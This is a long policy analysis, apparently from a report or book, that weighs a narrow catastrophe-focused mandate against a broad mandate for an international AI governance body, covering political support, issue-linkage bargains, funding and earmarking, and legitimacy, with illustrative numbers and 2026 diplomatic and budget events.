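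A broad mandate would solve little of this. Researchers can study hiring software with data from employers and job applicants, but the body's catastrophe team would need the same models and rare experts as a narrow body. Breadth might give the body more leverage, because a developer that shut out the catastrophe team would also annoy governments that wanted its models tested in their own languages. But breadth would also give the developer more to offer the body. If a company donated computing power worth $50 million to the body's education programme, the director might hesitate to criticise it after an accident.

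### Why companies might favour a narrow mandate

Critics suspect that AI companies support catastrophe-only oversight because it would leave their current products alone. A company that wants to avoid rules on bias and privacy has an obvious reason to say that the real danger lies in future systems. OpenAI's 2023 proposal fits the critics' suspicion, since it exempted weaker models from licences and audits. In 2022, OpenAI had also argued to European officials that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk under the AI Act, as *Time* reported in June 2023.

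The usual reply is that the narrow body's rules would cost the companies money too. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $12 billion a year. A three-month delay would cost it about $3 billion in sales, far more than a bias audit would. A company that only wanted to avoid costs would have little reason to support an inspectorate with the power to impose such delays.

The reply is weaker if the company doubts that the inspectorate will ever act. Suppose that supporting the proposal helps the company avoid $400 million in costs from rules on bias and privacy, and that a three-month delay would cost it $3 billion. If it sees a 5% chance of one such delay, the expected cost is $150 million, so supporting the proposal pays off. At 20%, the expected cost is $600 million, which is more than the company saves. This cost may have seemed distant in 2023, because OpenAI's founders expected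 the international agency to come last. As developers release models above the threshold, a narrow mandate covers more of their current products.

Companies might also welcome rules that cost their rivals more. Carpenter and Moss describe how the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust in factories once they had paid to comply. He inferred that they now liked the rules because newcomers would face the same expense. A frontier developer with a large safety team might have a similar reason to support strict testing. OpenAI's threshold would protect small developers at first, but a challenger would face the full rules just as it began to catch up. Carpenter and Moss reply to Viscusi that rules can also last because of inertia or public support.

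A narrow body could still be a good idea, and could avoid capture by companies, even if some of its supporters had bad motives. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only one interested man's prediction.

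The more serious worry is that companies could shape the mandate before the body exists. If governments left bias out of the mandate because developers lobbied them to, the body could follow its mandate faithfully and still serve the developers' interests. An observer who checked the body's work against its stated purpose would miss this unless they also asked whether the mandate itself served the public. Companies could shape a broad mandate too. One that mainly feared inspections might lobby for a body with so many topics to discuss that it never inspected anyone.

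## Political support: what each kind of mandate offers states

An international body can usually bind only the states that join it. Supporters of a narrow mandate argue that more states will join if there are fewer issues to disagree about. Others argue that a broad mandate attracts more states because it can include something each state wants.

### Fewer issues to disagree about

Bayer leaves privacy, bias and market regulation out of her proposed organisation mainly to win members, because she thinks governments with very different politics can still agree to prevent a disaster. She wants the European Union to launch the organisation but warns it against writing its own views on privacy or online content into the charter. The EU and other regional groups could adopt stricter rules in separate agreements, and the organisation could later add branches for ethics, human rights or data.

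Those later branches could make the organisation less attractive. A government that dislikes European privacy law might accept a pact on catastrophic risks, but be put off if it expects a privacy branch in ten years. The founders could require every member's consent for a new branch, but that would also make it harder to cover a catastrophic risk that nobody had foreseen.

Nabil also expects a broad agency to fail, because the UN's members have competing priorities and different political values. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people at the council's first meeting on AI risks, in 2023. A government that censors its citizens would have little reason to join a body that treated censorship software as a harm.

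However, Nabil doubts that a narrower mandate would solve the problem. He points out that China, Russia and the United States broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad but have no such agreement about long-term risks from AI. In 2023, Russia voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons and China abstained. He would have existing UN agencies deal with AI in their own fields, mostly through voluntary frameworks. The incidents of 2026 have since made loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation, but states that accept the danger may still disagree about who should have power over it.

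The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that a narrow mandate is enough to win political support. The September call for control of frontier models dealt mainly with catastrophic risk, yet neither the United States nor China signed it. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, which has a broad mandate, gained 38 founding members in a few months. But it requires very little of them, so its popularity may have nothing to do with its scope.

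### Trading one issue for another

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) expect states to put more issues into an agreement when the parties are numerous and varied, when they disagree about how to share the gains, or when they have strong reasons to cheat. If two states care about different issues, each can give way on the one that matters less to it. Linking issues can also discourage cheating, because a state that breaks its promise on one issue may lose what it gains from another.

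An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI. Suppose the states that host the leading developers ("frontier states") form one group and all other states form another. Each group will accept an agreement only if it gains more than it loses. A catastrophe pact is worth +10 to the frontier states, because each of them fears an accident in another's laboratories. It is worth −2 to the others, which would have to pay for inspections and accept limits on the models they can use, to prevent a disaster that seems remote to them. Capacity-building, meaning help with computing power, training and access to AI, is worth −3 to the frontier states and +6 to the others.

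| Agreement | Frontier states | Other states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe pact alone | +10 | −2 | Other states refuse |
| Capacity-building alone | −3 | +6 | Frontier states refuse |
| Both together | +7 | +4 | Both groups accept |
| Both, plus rules on online content | −2 | +6 | Frontier states refuse |

The frontier states lose 9 from the content rules in the last row, while the others gain only 2. This reduces the combined gain from 11 to 4, and the package fails. Capacity-building increases the combined gain, because the states that receive it gain more than the states that provide it lose. So negotiators should ask whether the members who want an issue included would gain more from it than the others would lose.

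The frontier states could also win support for a narrow pact by paying the other states. If they paid 3, they would still gain 7, and the others would gain 1. Capacity-building works better than cash in this example only because it is worth twice as much to the recipients as it costs to provide. A laboratory might be able to achieve that by offering foreign universities spare computing time, but an expensive data centre that the recipients lack the staff to run would be worth less to them than the cash spent on it.

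Linking issues can also reward bluffing. Suppose the other states actually value the catastrophe pact at +1 and would accept it alone. They could get capacity-building as well by claiming to lose 2 from the pact. If several groups try this with different demands, the negotiators may end up with the package in the last row.

### The nuclear, chemical and ozone bargains

Several older treaties combine a strict ban with benefits for the states that accept it. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 both to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that its help did not serve military purposes. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they received a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith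 on disarmament. Almost every state joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

Bayer uses the IAEA as one of her four models and describes its mandate as "nuclear safety". This omits the agency's duty to promote nuclear technology, which helped make it attractive to states with no nuclear industry. However, access to that technology was only one reason to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many governments feared a neighbour's bomb more than they wanted one of their own, so the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons benefited them as long as the neighbour also accepted it.

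The benefits may also have increased the danger. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the process of making and handling reactor fuel. Some of those states may have asked for the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the help may not have caused the weapons programmes. An AI body would still face a similar risk. A country could use donated chips to forecast harvests and later to train a model that designs pathogens. It would be safer to offer access to finished models, with the developer's safeguards in place, or help with running safety tests.

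Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a right to trade chemicals and share chemical knowledge for peaceful purposes, and requires them to drop restrictions on each other that conflict with the treaty. Many developing countries took this as a promise to end the export controls coordinated by the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western states. The group's members kept their controls, and the two sides have argued about the article ever since. The convention still has 193 members, which may have joined less for Article XI than to have their rivals disarm or to avoid the convention's restrictions on trading certain chemicals with non-members.

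The Montreal Protocol provides the best evidence that benefits can win members. China and India stayed out at first, partly because replacing ozone-depleting chemicals would be expensive. In 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had asked for such help, so the money probably influenced them. But the protocol also restricted trade in the banned chemicals with non-members, and it gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply.

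All these benefits were closely connected to the bans. The Montreal fund pays for replacing harmful chemicals, not for schools or roads. An equivalent fund for AI might help countries set up testing laboratories, replace unsafe models and respond to incidents. These treaties therefore support adding related benefits to a catastrophe pact but provide little reason to give the same body authority over bias or jobs.

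They are also successes, so they can't show how often such bargains fail. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a counterexample. Its negotiators put navigation, fishing, the continental shelf and deep-seabed mining into one package. The United States wanted the navigation rules, but President Ronald Reagan refused to sign in 1982 because of the mining rules. Governments revised those rules in 1994, and most industrial countries then joined, but the United States has still not ratified the convention. The mining rules had the same effect on the United States as the content rules had in the example.

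Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, suggest when states will need to link issues. If states harm one another about equally, they tend to make narrow agreements in which each stops because the others do. If the harm goes mostly one way, the victims need another way to persuade the states causing it to stop. Strong victims tend to threaten sanctions, while weaker ones tend to offer rewards. In one of their cases, the Netherlands agreed to pay part of the cost of reducing salt pollution in the Rhine from French potash mines upstream.

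Loss of control could fit either pattern. If the United States and China each fear the other's laboratories, they have a reason to make a narrow deal. Most other states are more like the Netherlands: an escaped American model could damage their hospitals and banks, but they have no comparable laboratories to restrain in return. They would have to offer the frontier states something or threaten them, whereas in the table the frontier states make the offers.

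### Many members or strict rules

Stricter rules attract fewer states, even as part of a well-chosen package. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) call this the "breadth versus depth" dilemma, where breadth is the number of states that take part and depth is how much the agreement requires of them. Their example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Negotiators let each country choose its own emissions target, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

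A narrow mandate could ease the trade-off between wide membership and strict obligations. A government that would never let foreign inspectors examine all its companies' AI products might let them check for one danger, such as help with biological weapons. Linking issues could also ease the trade-off by offering states benefits in one area in return for accepting stricter rules in another. But founders can also attract many members by combining a broad mandate with weak obligations, which does not make the rules any stricter.

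The number of members also matters less for catastrophic AI risk than for climate change, because so few countries build frontier models. Suppose developers release 40 frontier models a year, each with one dangerous flaw. American companies release 25, Chinese companies 10 and companies elsewhere 5. A strict test finds 80% of the flaws and a light one finds 20%. Testers would find 8 flaws if every country agreed to the light test, 4 if every country except the United States and China agreed to the strict test, and 28 if only those two countries agreed to the strict test.

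Even a pact between two countries could be useful, but it would not cover models built elsewhere, and a developer might move to avoid it. Other states would also have no say in rules that affected them.

### What governments and companies asked for in 2026

The Security Council's meeting on 23 September showed how far the main governments and companies agreed. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted governments to ban AI-assisted work on biological weapons, agree on how to test models, improve evaluation and verification, and set up international reporting of serious safety incidents. All of these proposals could fit a narrow mandate, and they don't require a single organisation, since existing bodies or separate agreements could cover each one.

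Sam Altman of OpenAI was less specific. He told the Council that AI laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He said that governments accountable to their people should help shape those decisions, and that this would require international cooperation. He drew a comparison with earlier times when rival countries worked together in response to a powerful new technology. He and Amodei both said that no single actor should dominate AI, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). That concern is harder to fit into a narrow mandate, because a company or government could dominate AI without losing control of it or killing anyone.

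Britain and France supported more public control of AI but did not settle its scope. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. Neither proposed a list of issues to exclude in the short accounts of their speeches in Hürriyet Daily News.

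China wanted safety and development in the same framework. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response, cross-border cooperation and action against terrorists who misuse AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also said AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, developing countries should have a greater say, and the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. He invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China had made a similar connection in May, when Fu told a group of countries interested in AI capacity-building that global governance had to keep pace with the technology (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

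This resembles the third row of the table, which combines safety rules and capacity-building. But Fu also defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and criticised exclusive technology clubs that force countries to take sides. A treaty that turned those complaints into a right to buy advanced chips would conflict with American export controls. The US Commerce Department tightened those controls further on 16 November, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times. Capacity-building that included such chips might leave the United States worse off by far more than 3. If the frontier states' loss from capacity-building were 12 in the example, the package would leave them 2 worse off overall and they would refuse it, even without any content rules.

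The United States took the clearest position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said the United States had already worked with frontier laboratories on testing, and he saw no reason to constrain AI with new global structures. He said other countries should pass their own laws and develop their own expertise, and he supported international cooperation as a way to share best practices.

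Amodei was therefore asking for much more than his own government would accept. The heads of two of the largest companies had publicly asked for international cooperation, so Washington's resistance to common testing standards and incident reporting can't be explained simply as a favour to those companies. But companies also lobby in private, and smaller developers and chip makers may want something different.

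### Whether Washington objects to breadth

In their statements, American officials object mainly to international authority itself, whatever its scope. In February, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI because of its "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would not stifle its growth. Neither suggested that he would accept a regulator limited to catastrophic risks.

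The United States also endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration, which covered many issues, from economic development to trusted AI, but was voluntary and gave no one authority over the country. This suggests that breadth alone does not make a text unacceptable to the United States. A year earlier, however, it refused to sign the Paris statement, which was also non-binding, and this shows that it can object to a text's content too.

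Washington has been more willing to work with China on narrow subjects. Before their September summit, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, Reuters reported. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat wider plan. He said the new dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings and provide a direct channel for warnings, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two sides would also exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", he said, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

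After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The leaders reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, but VOA reported that it did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

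These positions are consistent if Trump is willing to coordinate with China but not to let an international body overrule the United States. The bilateral talks cover a narrow range of issues, which may have made them easier to start. But they also involve only one other government, create no inspection body, and leave each side free to withdraw. Any of these features could explain why the United States agreed to them.

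In the earlier example, every frontier state gained 10 from a narrow catastrophe pact. Suppose instead that the United States expects to lose 4 from the pact, because inspectors would spend most of their time on American companies and the country already trusts its own oversight. Adding capacity-building would increase its loss to 7. Supporters of either kind of mandate can't win it over by changing the scope unless the package includes something it wants.

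Other countries could instead make staying out worse for the United States. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, proposed that every country pass a national law barring AI companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. If countries did this together and the United States lost 9 from losing customers, joining even at −7 would be the better choice. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in a similar way. But the United States could respond with tariffs or by cutting off access to its models, and a country whose hospitals and banks run on American AI might not want to take that risk.

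Washington can also use exports to offer the benefits that would normally make a broad mandate attractive. In February, Kratsios promoted American AI exports to countries that want to adopt AI quickly without building everything themselves. China can offer training and joint projects through the World AI Cooperation Organisation. If countries can already get AI from either power, they have less reason to accept a pact on catastrophic risk in exchange for it.

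The United States has accepted international inspectors before. As a recognised nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it doesn't have to open all its nuclear sites, but it voluntarily lets the IAEA inspect some civilian ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets inspectors visit American chemical plants. The Senate approved the convention in 1997, and Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds.

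American governments have accepted international authority over American companies before, but that was under a different president and Senate, and it concerned weapons that the country had already decided to destroy. Trump wants to protect a lead over China in AI. A proposal to inspect American and Chinese laboratories only for help with biological weapons, with a similar national-security exemption, would test his administration's position much better. If Washington rejected that as firmly as it rejects a global regulator, narrowing the mandate further would probably not help.

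## Funding: how scope affects who pays

A government can join an international body and pay nothing, or pay only for the parts it likes. How much this matters depends on the type of funding the body relies on.

Assessed contributions are dues that member states must pay under an agreed scale. The chemical weapons organisation, for example, uses the UN's scale, adjusted for differences in membership (OPCW, 2025). Voluntary contributions are gifts, and an earmarked contribution is a gift that the body can spend only on the purpose the donor chose.

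The share of a body's budget that is earmarked can matter more than the budget's size. Suppose a broad AI body has 100 units, with 20 from dues and 80 from gifts that donors have earmarked, 70 for training and access and 10 for catastrophic risk. Its members vote to spend half the budget on catastrophic risk, but the body can spend at most 30 units there, and less once dues have covered rent and payroll. A smaller body with 70 units, all from dues, could follow the same vote and spend 35.

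A narrow mandate would rule out the 70 units for training, but donors could still choose which catastrophic risks their money addresses. They might pay generously for work on bioweapons and give nothing for work on loss of control.

Earmarking can also help. If most members of a broad body cared little about catastrophic risk, one worried government could pay for that work on its own. But the other members might respond by spending less of the body's dues on it. Suppose the body already spends 10 units of dues on catastrophic risk and Japan gives another 10 for the same purpose. The other members could then move 8 units of dues to training, so Japan's gift would add only 2 units to the work on catastrophic risk. In a narrow body, any dues that the gift freed would still go to some catastrophic risk.

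### The chemical, nuclear and health budgets

The OPCW deals only with chemical weapons. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites but also promotes nuclear power and the use of nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. The World Health Organization (WHO) covers almost everything to do with health. The table compares their latest budgets, using OPCW (2025), the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and the budget that WHO's members approved in May 2025.

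| | OPCW, 2026 | IAEA, 2026 | WHO, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | €82.9 million | €758.9 million | $4.2 billion over two years |
| **Share from dues** | 96% | 58% | A little under a third |
| **Missing dues** | A quarter of the budget by November 2026 | €124.2 million outstanding for 2025 | About $260 million from the United States when it left |
| **Early cuts** | Inspections of chemical plants | The yearly increase for inflation | Staff and headquarters departments |

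The budget shares covered by dues are not quite comparable. The OPCW's budget leaves out its voluntary trust funds, while the IAEA's includes voluntary contributions that the agency has yet to raise. WHO's budget leaves out polio eradication and emergency appeals, which depend heavily on donors. Even so, the OPCW, which has the narrowest mandate, relies most on dues, and WHO, which has the broadest, relies least.

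That did not give the OPCW steady funding. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November 2026 that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget. An outside expert said in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) that by October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year. If it had paid nothing more by late November, US arrears made up about two-thirds of the gap.

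The organisation had also used up an €8 million reserve. Dallafior planned to freeze some work in December and warned that planned operations would stop on 1 January unless members paid very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November. But both restricted the money to particular trust funds, such as those for Syria and training, so the organisation could not use it to cover the shortfall, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026).

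OPCW members cut inspections of chemical plants, part of the organisation's central task, from 241 to 210 for 2026, although they planned to return to 241 in 2027. India objected in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the organisation could have kept all 241 without a larger budget. A narrow body has fewer side activities to cut, so a shortage of money affects its main work sooner.

Even in a body with a narrow mandate, members can also withhold the share of their dues that would fund a task they dislike. Russia and China opposed the OPCW's 2020 budget, which paid for the team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks. The budget passed by 106 votes to 19, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* (2019). Russia then withheld the part of its dues that would pay for the team, as a foreign ministry spokeswoman confirmed in Sputnik's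 *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023).

The IAEA relies on dues for most of its inspection work. Nuclear verification requires €223.7 million in 2026, and 77% of that comes from the regular budget, which is funded almost entirely by dues. Technical cooperation, the help that made the agency attractive to poorer states, depends mainly on voluntary contributions. Dues pay for the staff who manage it, but the €129.1 million for projects comes from outside the regular budget. According to G77 (2025), a statement by the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, unfunded projects came to about €59 million in 2025, nearly 60% of the technical cooperation fund's budget.

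The IAEA's broad mandate did not leave its inspectors short of money, as their work rests on treaty obligations. Its nuclear security work has been less well funded. That work includes helping countries keep nuclear material away from terrorists, so it closely matches a focus on mass-casualty risk. The agency needs €50.3 million for it in 2026, but the regular budget provides only €7.3 million. Donors must supply the rest, and they can stop giving if another danger seems more urgent.

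The agency's members also froze the regular budget at its 2025 level, refusing a 3.8% increase for inflation in each of the next two years. If prices rise at that rate, the budget will buy about 7% less in 2027 than in 2025. Members spread the freeze across all six main programmes instead of cutting the others to protect inspection.

By June 2026, the IAEA had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's dues, according to EU (2026), a statement to the agency's board. These members included some of the largest contributors. The United States and China together owe 45% of the dues, and both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The agency had faced a similar crisis in 2023, when members owed more than €200 million, as World Nuclear News'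 *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported.

WHO has a broad mandate but depends on voluntary contributions. In 2020–21, donors tightly earmarked nearly nine-tenths of these contributions. For years, polio eradication was one of WHO's largest programmes, partly because the Gates Foundation and others paid specifically for it. Members decided in 2022 to raise dues in stages until they covered half of the core budget. Before the increases were complete, President Trump announced that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. WHO's members cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%. The organisation then cut about a quarter of its staff and reduced its headquarters departments from 76 to 34.

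The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO), which has a broad health mandate, but stayed in the chemical and nuclear bodies. This fits the idea that rich states are more loyal to bodies that deal with security, but Trump also had specific complaints about the WHO's response to Covid-19 and the size of American dues. Membership also does not guarantee funding. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that Washington reportedly limited money for two such agencies even though the State Department had described them as directly serving American security and economic interests.

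Scope affects voluntary contributions more than dues, because a broad body offers donors more things to fund. If a narrow body and a broad one had the same members and both used the UN's scale of assessments, the United States would owe the most dues to each.

### Research on earmarking

Erin Graham's *Transforming International Institutions* (2023) traces how earmarking spread through the UN. The founders expected members to decide together how to spend a common budget. From the 1960s, governments adopted rules that let donors choose what their contributions would pay for. The changes looked harmless because they only added money. But these contributions eventually outgrew the common budgets in much of the UN system, and spending decisions moved from members' meetings to agreements between individual donors and UN staff. Graham's evidence is mainly historical, so the book explains how members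 lost control but is less able to measure what they lost.

In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg studied 7,571 projects that five development organisations, including the World Bank, approved between 1990 and 2020. Projects with earmarked money tended to perform worse and be less cost-effective. The researchers attribute this to each donor wanting its own reports, which take up staff time.

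Donors may also earmark money for projects that were already likely to go badly, such as those in war zones, though the researchers tried to allow for this in their World Bank analysis. Testing an AI model is also not much like running a development project, and a donor that paid for one well-defined series of tests might need very few reports. The finding is most worrying for a small AI body with many donors, whose testers could spend weeks explaining the same work to each donor.

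Reinsberg, Heinzel and Siauwijaya later assembled data on earmarked contributions from about 50 donors to some 340 international organisations, in *Tracking Earmarked Funding to International Organizations* (2024). Combining data like these with a measure of scope could show whether narrow bodies receive steadier funding. None of these three works tests that, and comparing the budgets of three organisations can't settle it because they also differ in age, size and powers.

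### What to expect for AI

Either a narrow or a broad mandate could leave work on catastrophic AI risk short of money. Supporters of a broad mandate expect a narrow body to appeal to only a few rich states, and to lose its funding when their interest fades. Supporters of a narrow mandate reply that a broad body may have more funders and still give its catastrophe unit very little.

Suppose five rich states each give 20 units a year to a narrow body, which spends all the money on catastrophic risk. A broad body receives 300 units a year from 100 states and spends a tenth of that, 30 units, on the same risk. If three of the five states stopped paying, the narrow body would still spend more on it than the broad body, 40 units to 30. It would spend less only if at least four stopped.

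How likely that is depends on whether the payers lose interest separately or together. If each has a 20% chance of leaving within ten years and decides independently, the chance that at least four of the five leave is under 1%. If they all respond to public mood in the same way, and so stay or leave together, the chance is 20%. The second case may be closer to the truth, because the Hugging Face incident alarmed many governments at once and several quiet years could reassure them all together. The broad body's catastrophe unit faces the same danger, since members could cut its share of the budget from a tenth to a twentieth without anyone leaving.

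When a body depends on one payer, that payer can change what the body does without withdrawing its money. The national safety institutes are in this position. Britain announced £100 million for the forerunner of its institute in April 2023, and ministers kept funding the institute after a change of government the following year. In 2024, the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute, which also survived a change of government, but the new administration changed its tasks.

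The British institute has also attracted gifts for a narrow purpose. The backers of its alignment project included the Canadian institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, which shows that governments, companies and charities will pay for work on controlling AI. It also means that an AI developer is paying a small part of the cost of research that might justify restrictions on its own models.

The UN's scientific panel has a broad mandate but no dues of its own. In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources, so the panel depends largely on what the UN can spare. One clear advantage is that even countries that oppose the panel owe dues to the regular budget that helps support it. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026 but still owes those dues, whereas it could have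 given nothing under a voluntary system.

However, the regular budget is short of cash. The UN began 2026 with no liquidity reserves, and by the end of April its members had yet to pay about $2.8 billion in regular-budget dues, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). The approved budget for the whole year was $3.45 billion. Because the panel's support comes from this budget, nearly every government is supposed to help pay for it, but the panel has to compete for money with the UN's work on peace, development and human rights.

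## Legitimacy: whose concerns the body is seen to serve

A body can claim to act for nearly every government when each has a vote in it and helps pay for it, as the UN's panel can. A few rich states could probably set up a body for catastrophic AI risk more quickly, but other countries might ask why they should follow its rules.

### Two senses and two sources

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, separate two meanings of "legitimate". In the normative sense, a legitimate institution has a right to rule, which includes making rules and penalising those who break them. In the sociological sense, people widely believe that it has that right. Clever publicity or a false rumour could lead people to trust an AI body more or less than it deserves.

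Legitimacy in either sense can rest on fair procedure or on good results, which the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called "input" and "output" legitimacy. An AI body's procedure is fair if the people its decisions affect have a say, can see its reasons and can appeal. Its results are good if, for example, it finds dangerous flaws before models reach the public.

Suppose the United States and China set up a narrow body, and its inspectors find a flaw that would have let a terrorist use a new model to design a virus. The developer fixes the flaw, which makes people in Kenya safer too. The body got a good result, but its procedure was poor from Kenya's point of view, because Kenya had no vote and no right to see the inspectors' reasons. If the inspectors keep the flaw secret, Kenyans won't even know that they benefited. In the UN's Dialogue, by contrast, every government may speak, but nobody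 there can stop the release of a flawed model.

Because a narrow body's successes would be mostly invisible, it would depend more than a broad one on fair procedure to win trust.

### The objection from present harms

Critics can put their case against a catastrophe-only body in four steps:

1. The harms from AI that most people now meet are bias, surveillance, lost work and exclusion from the technology itself.
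2. A body that deals only with catastrophe ignores those harms.
3. Rich states and their companies are the ones most afraid of catastrophe, so the body ranks their fears first.
4. People whose concerns a body leaves out need not defer to it.

Governments in Africa, Latin America and Asia have often asked for more than protection from disaster. About a week before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI, which drew on principles such as fairness, non-discrimination and privacy. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) calls for an approach centred on Africa and its development. At the Paris summit in 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the global South, which most lacks computing power, talent, data and money.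 That July, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, declared that global governance of AI should reduce risks and address the needs of all countries.

Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm from AI. Their statements support an objection to a mandate that covers only catastrophic risk, but not to one that includes it among other concerns.

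Arthur Gwagwa, who is Zimbabwean, and his Utrecht University colleague Warmhold Mollema go further, arguing that what counts as AI's "worst case" depends on the culture of whoever is judging. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), they set aside runaway superintelligence and describe a worst case they find more realistic, in which no inclusive international forum exists and AI governance serves rich, mostly Western countries and companies. Poorer countries are then "at the AI superpowers' whim" in how their rights and needs are defined.

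They call this domination, a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On his account, one party dominates another if it can arbitrarily restrict the other's choices, even if the other never notices. For example, a narrow body might order the withdrawal of a freely available model because it could help someone make a pathogen, while clinics in Malawi might be using the model to translate medical advice into Chichewa. Even if the order were right, the body would be dominating Malawians if they had no say in the order and no way to challenge it.

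However, this argument is mainly about who chooses the scope. Gwagwa and Mollema want countries to agree on the main benefits and harms of AI and on how to coordinate their rules. If Malawi and other poorer countries participated fully in that discussion and decided that one new body should deal only with catastrophe, the charge of domination would be much weaker.

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis doubts the danger itself. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), he re-examined two works from that year which predict that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He questioned each step in their reasoning, from an explosive growth in machine intelligence to superintelligence and then to lethal goals. He was writing before the Hugging Face incident, which does not establish any of those steps. But a narrow body doesn't need a forecast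 of extinction to justify its work, because escaped agents that shut down hospitals in ten countries would be reason enough.

Chesterman and Hall, writing from Singapore and Britain, object to leaving the governance of AI to the countries that build it, because AI will also change schools, hospitals and labour markets in other countries. They expect many states to adopt rules from elsewhere that they had no say in making. Yet they would let a coalition of willing states start an agency without every country's agreement and build its legitimacy over time.

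### How strong the objection is

The first step is hard to dispute, at least for now. People in rich countries share some of the concern about exclusion. A June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans see AI increasing the gap between rich and poor countries.

The third step is too simple, because experts' worries don't divide into catastrophe and everything else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each choose three of 24 risks as the most worrying for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. A narrow mandate would cover most of the first category and largely leave out the other two.

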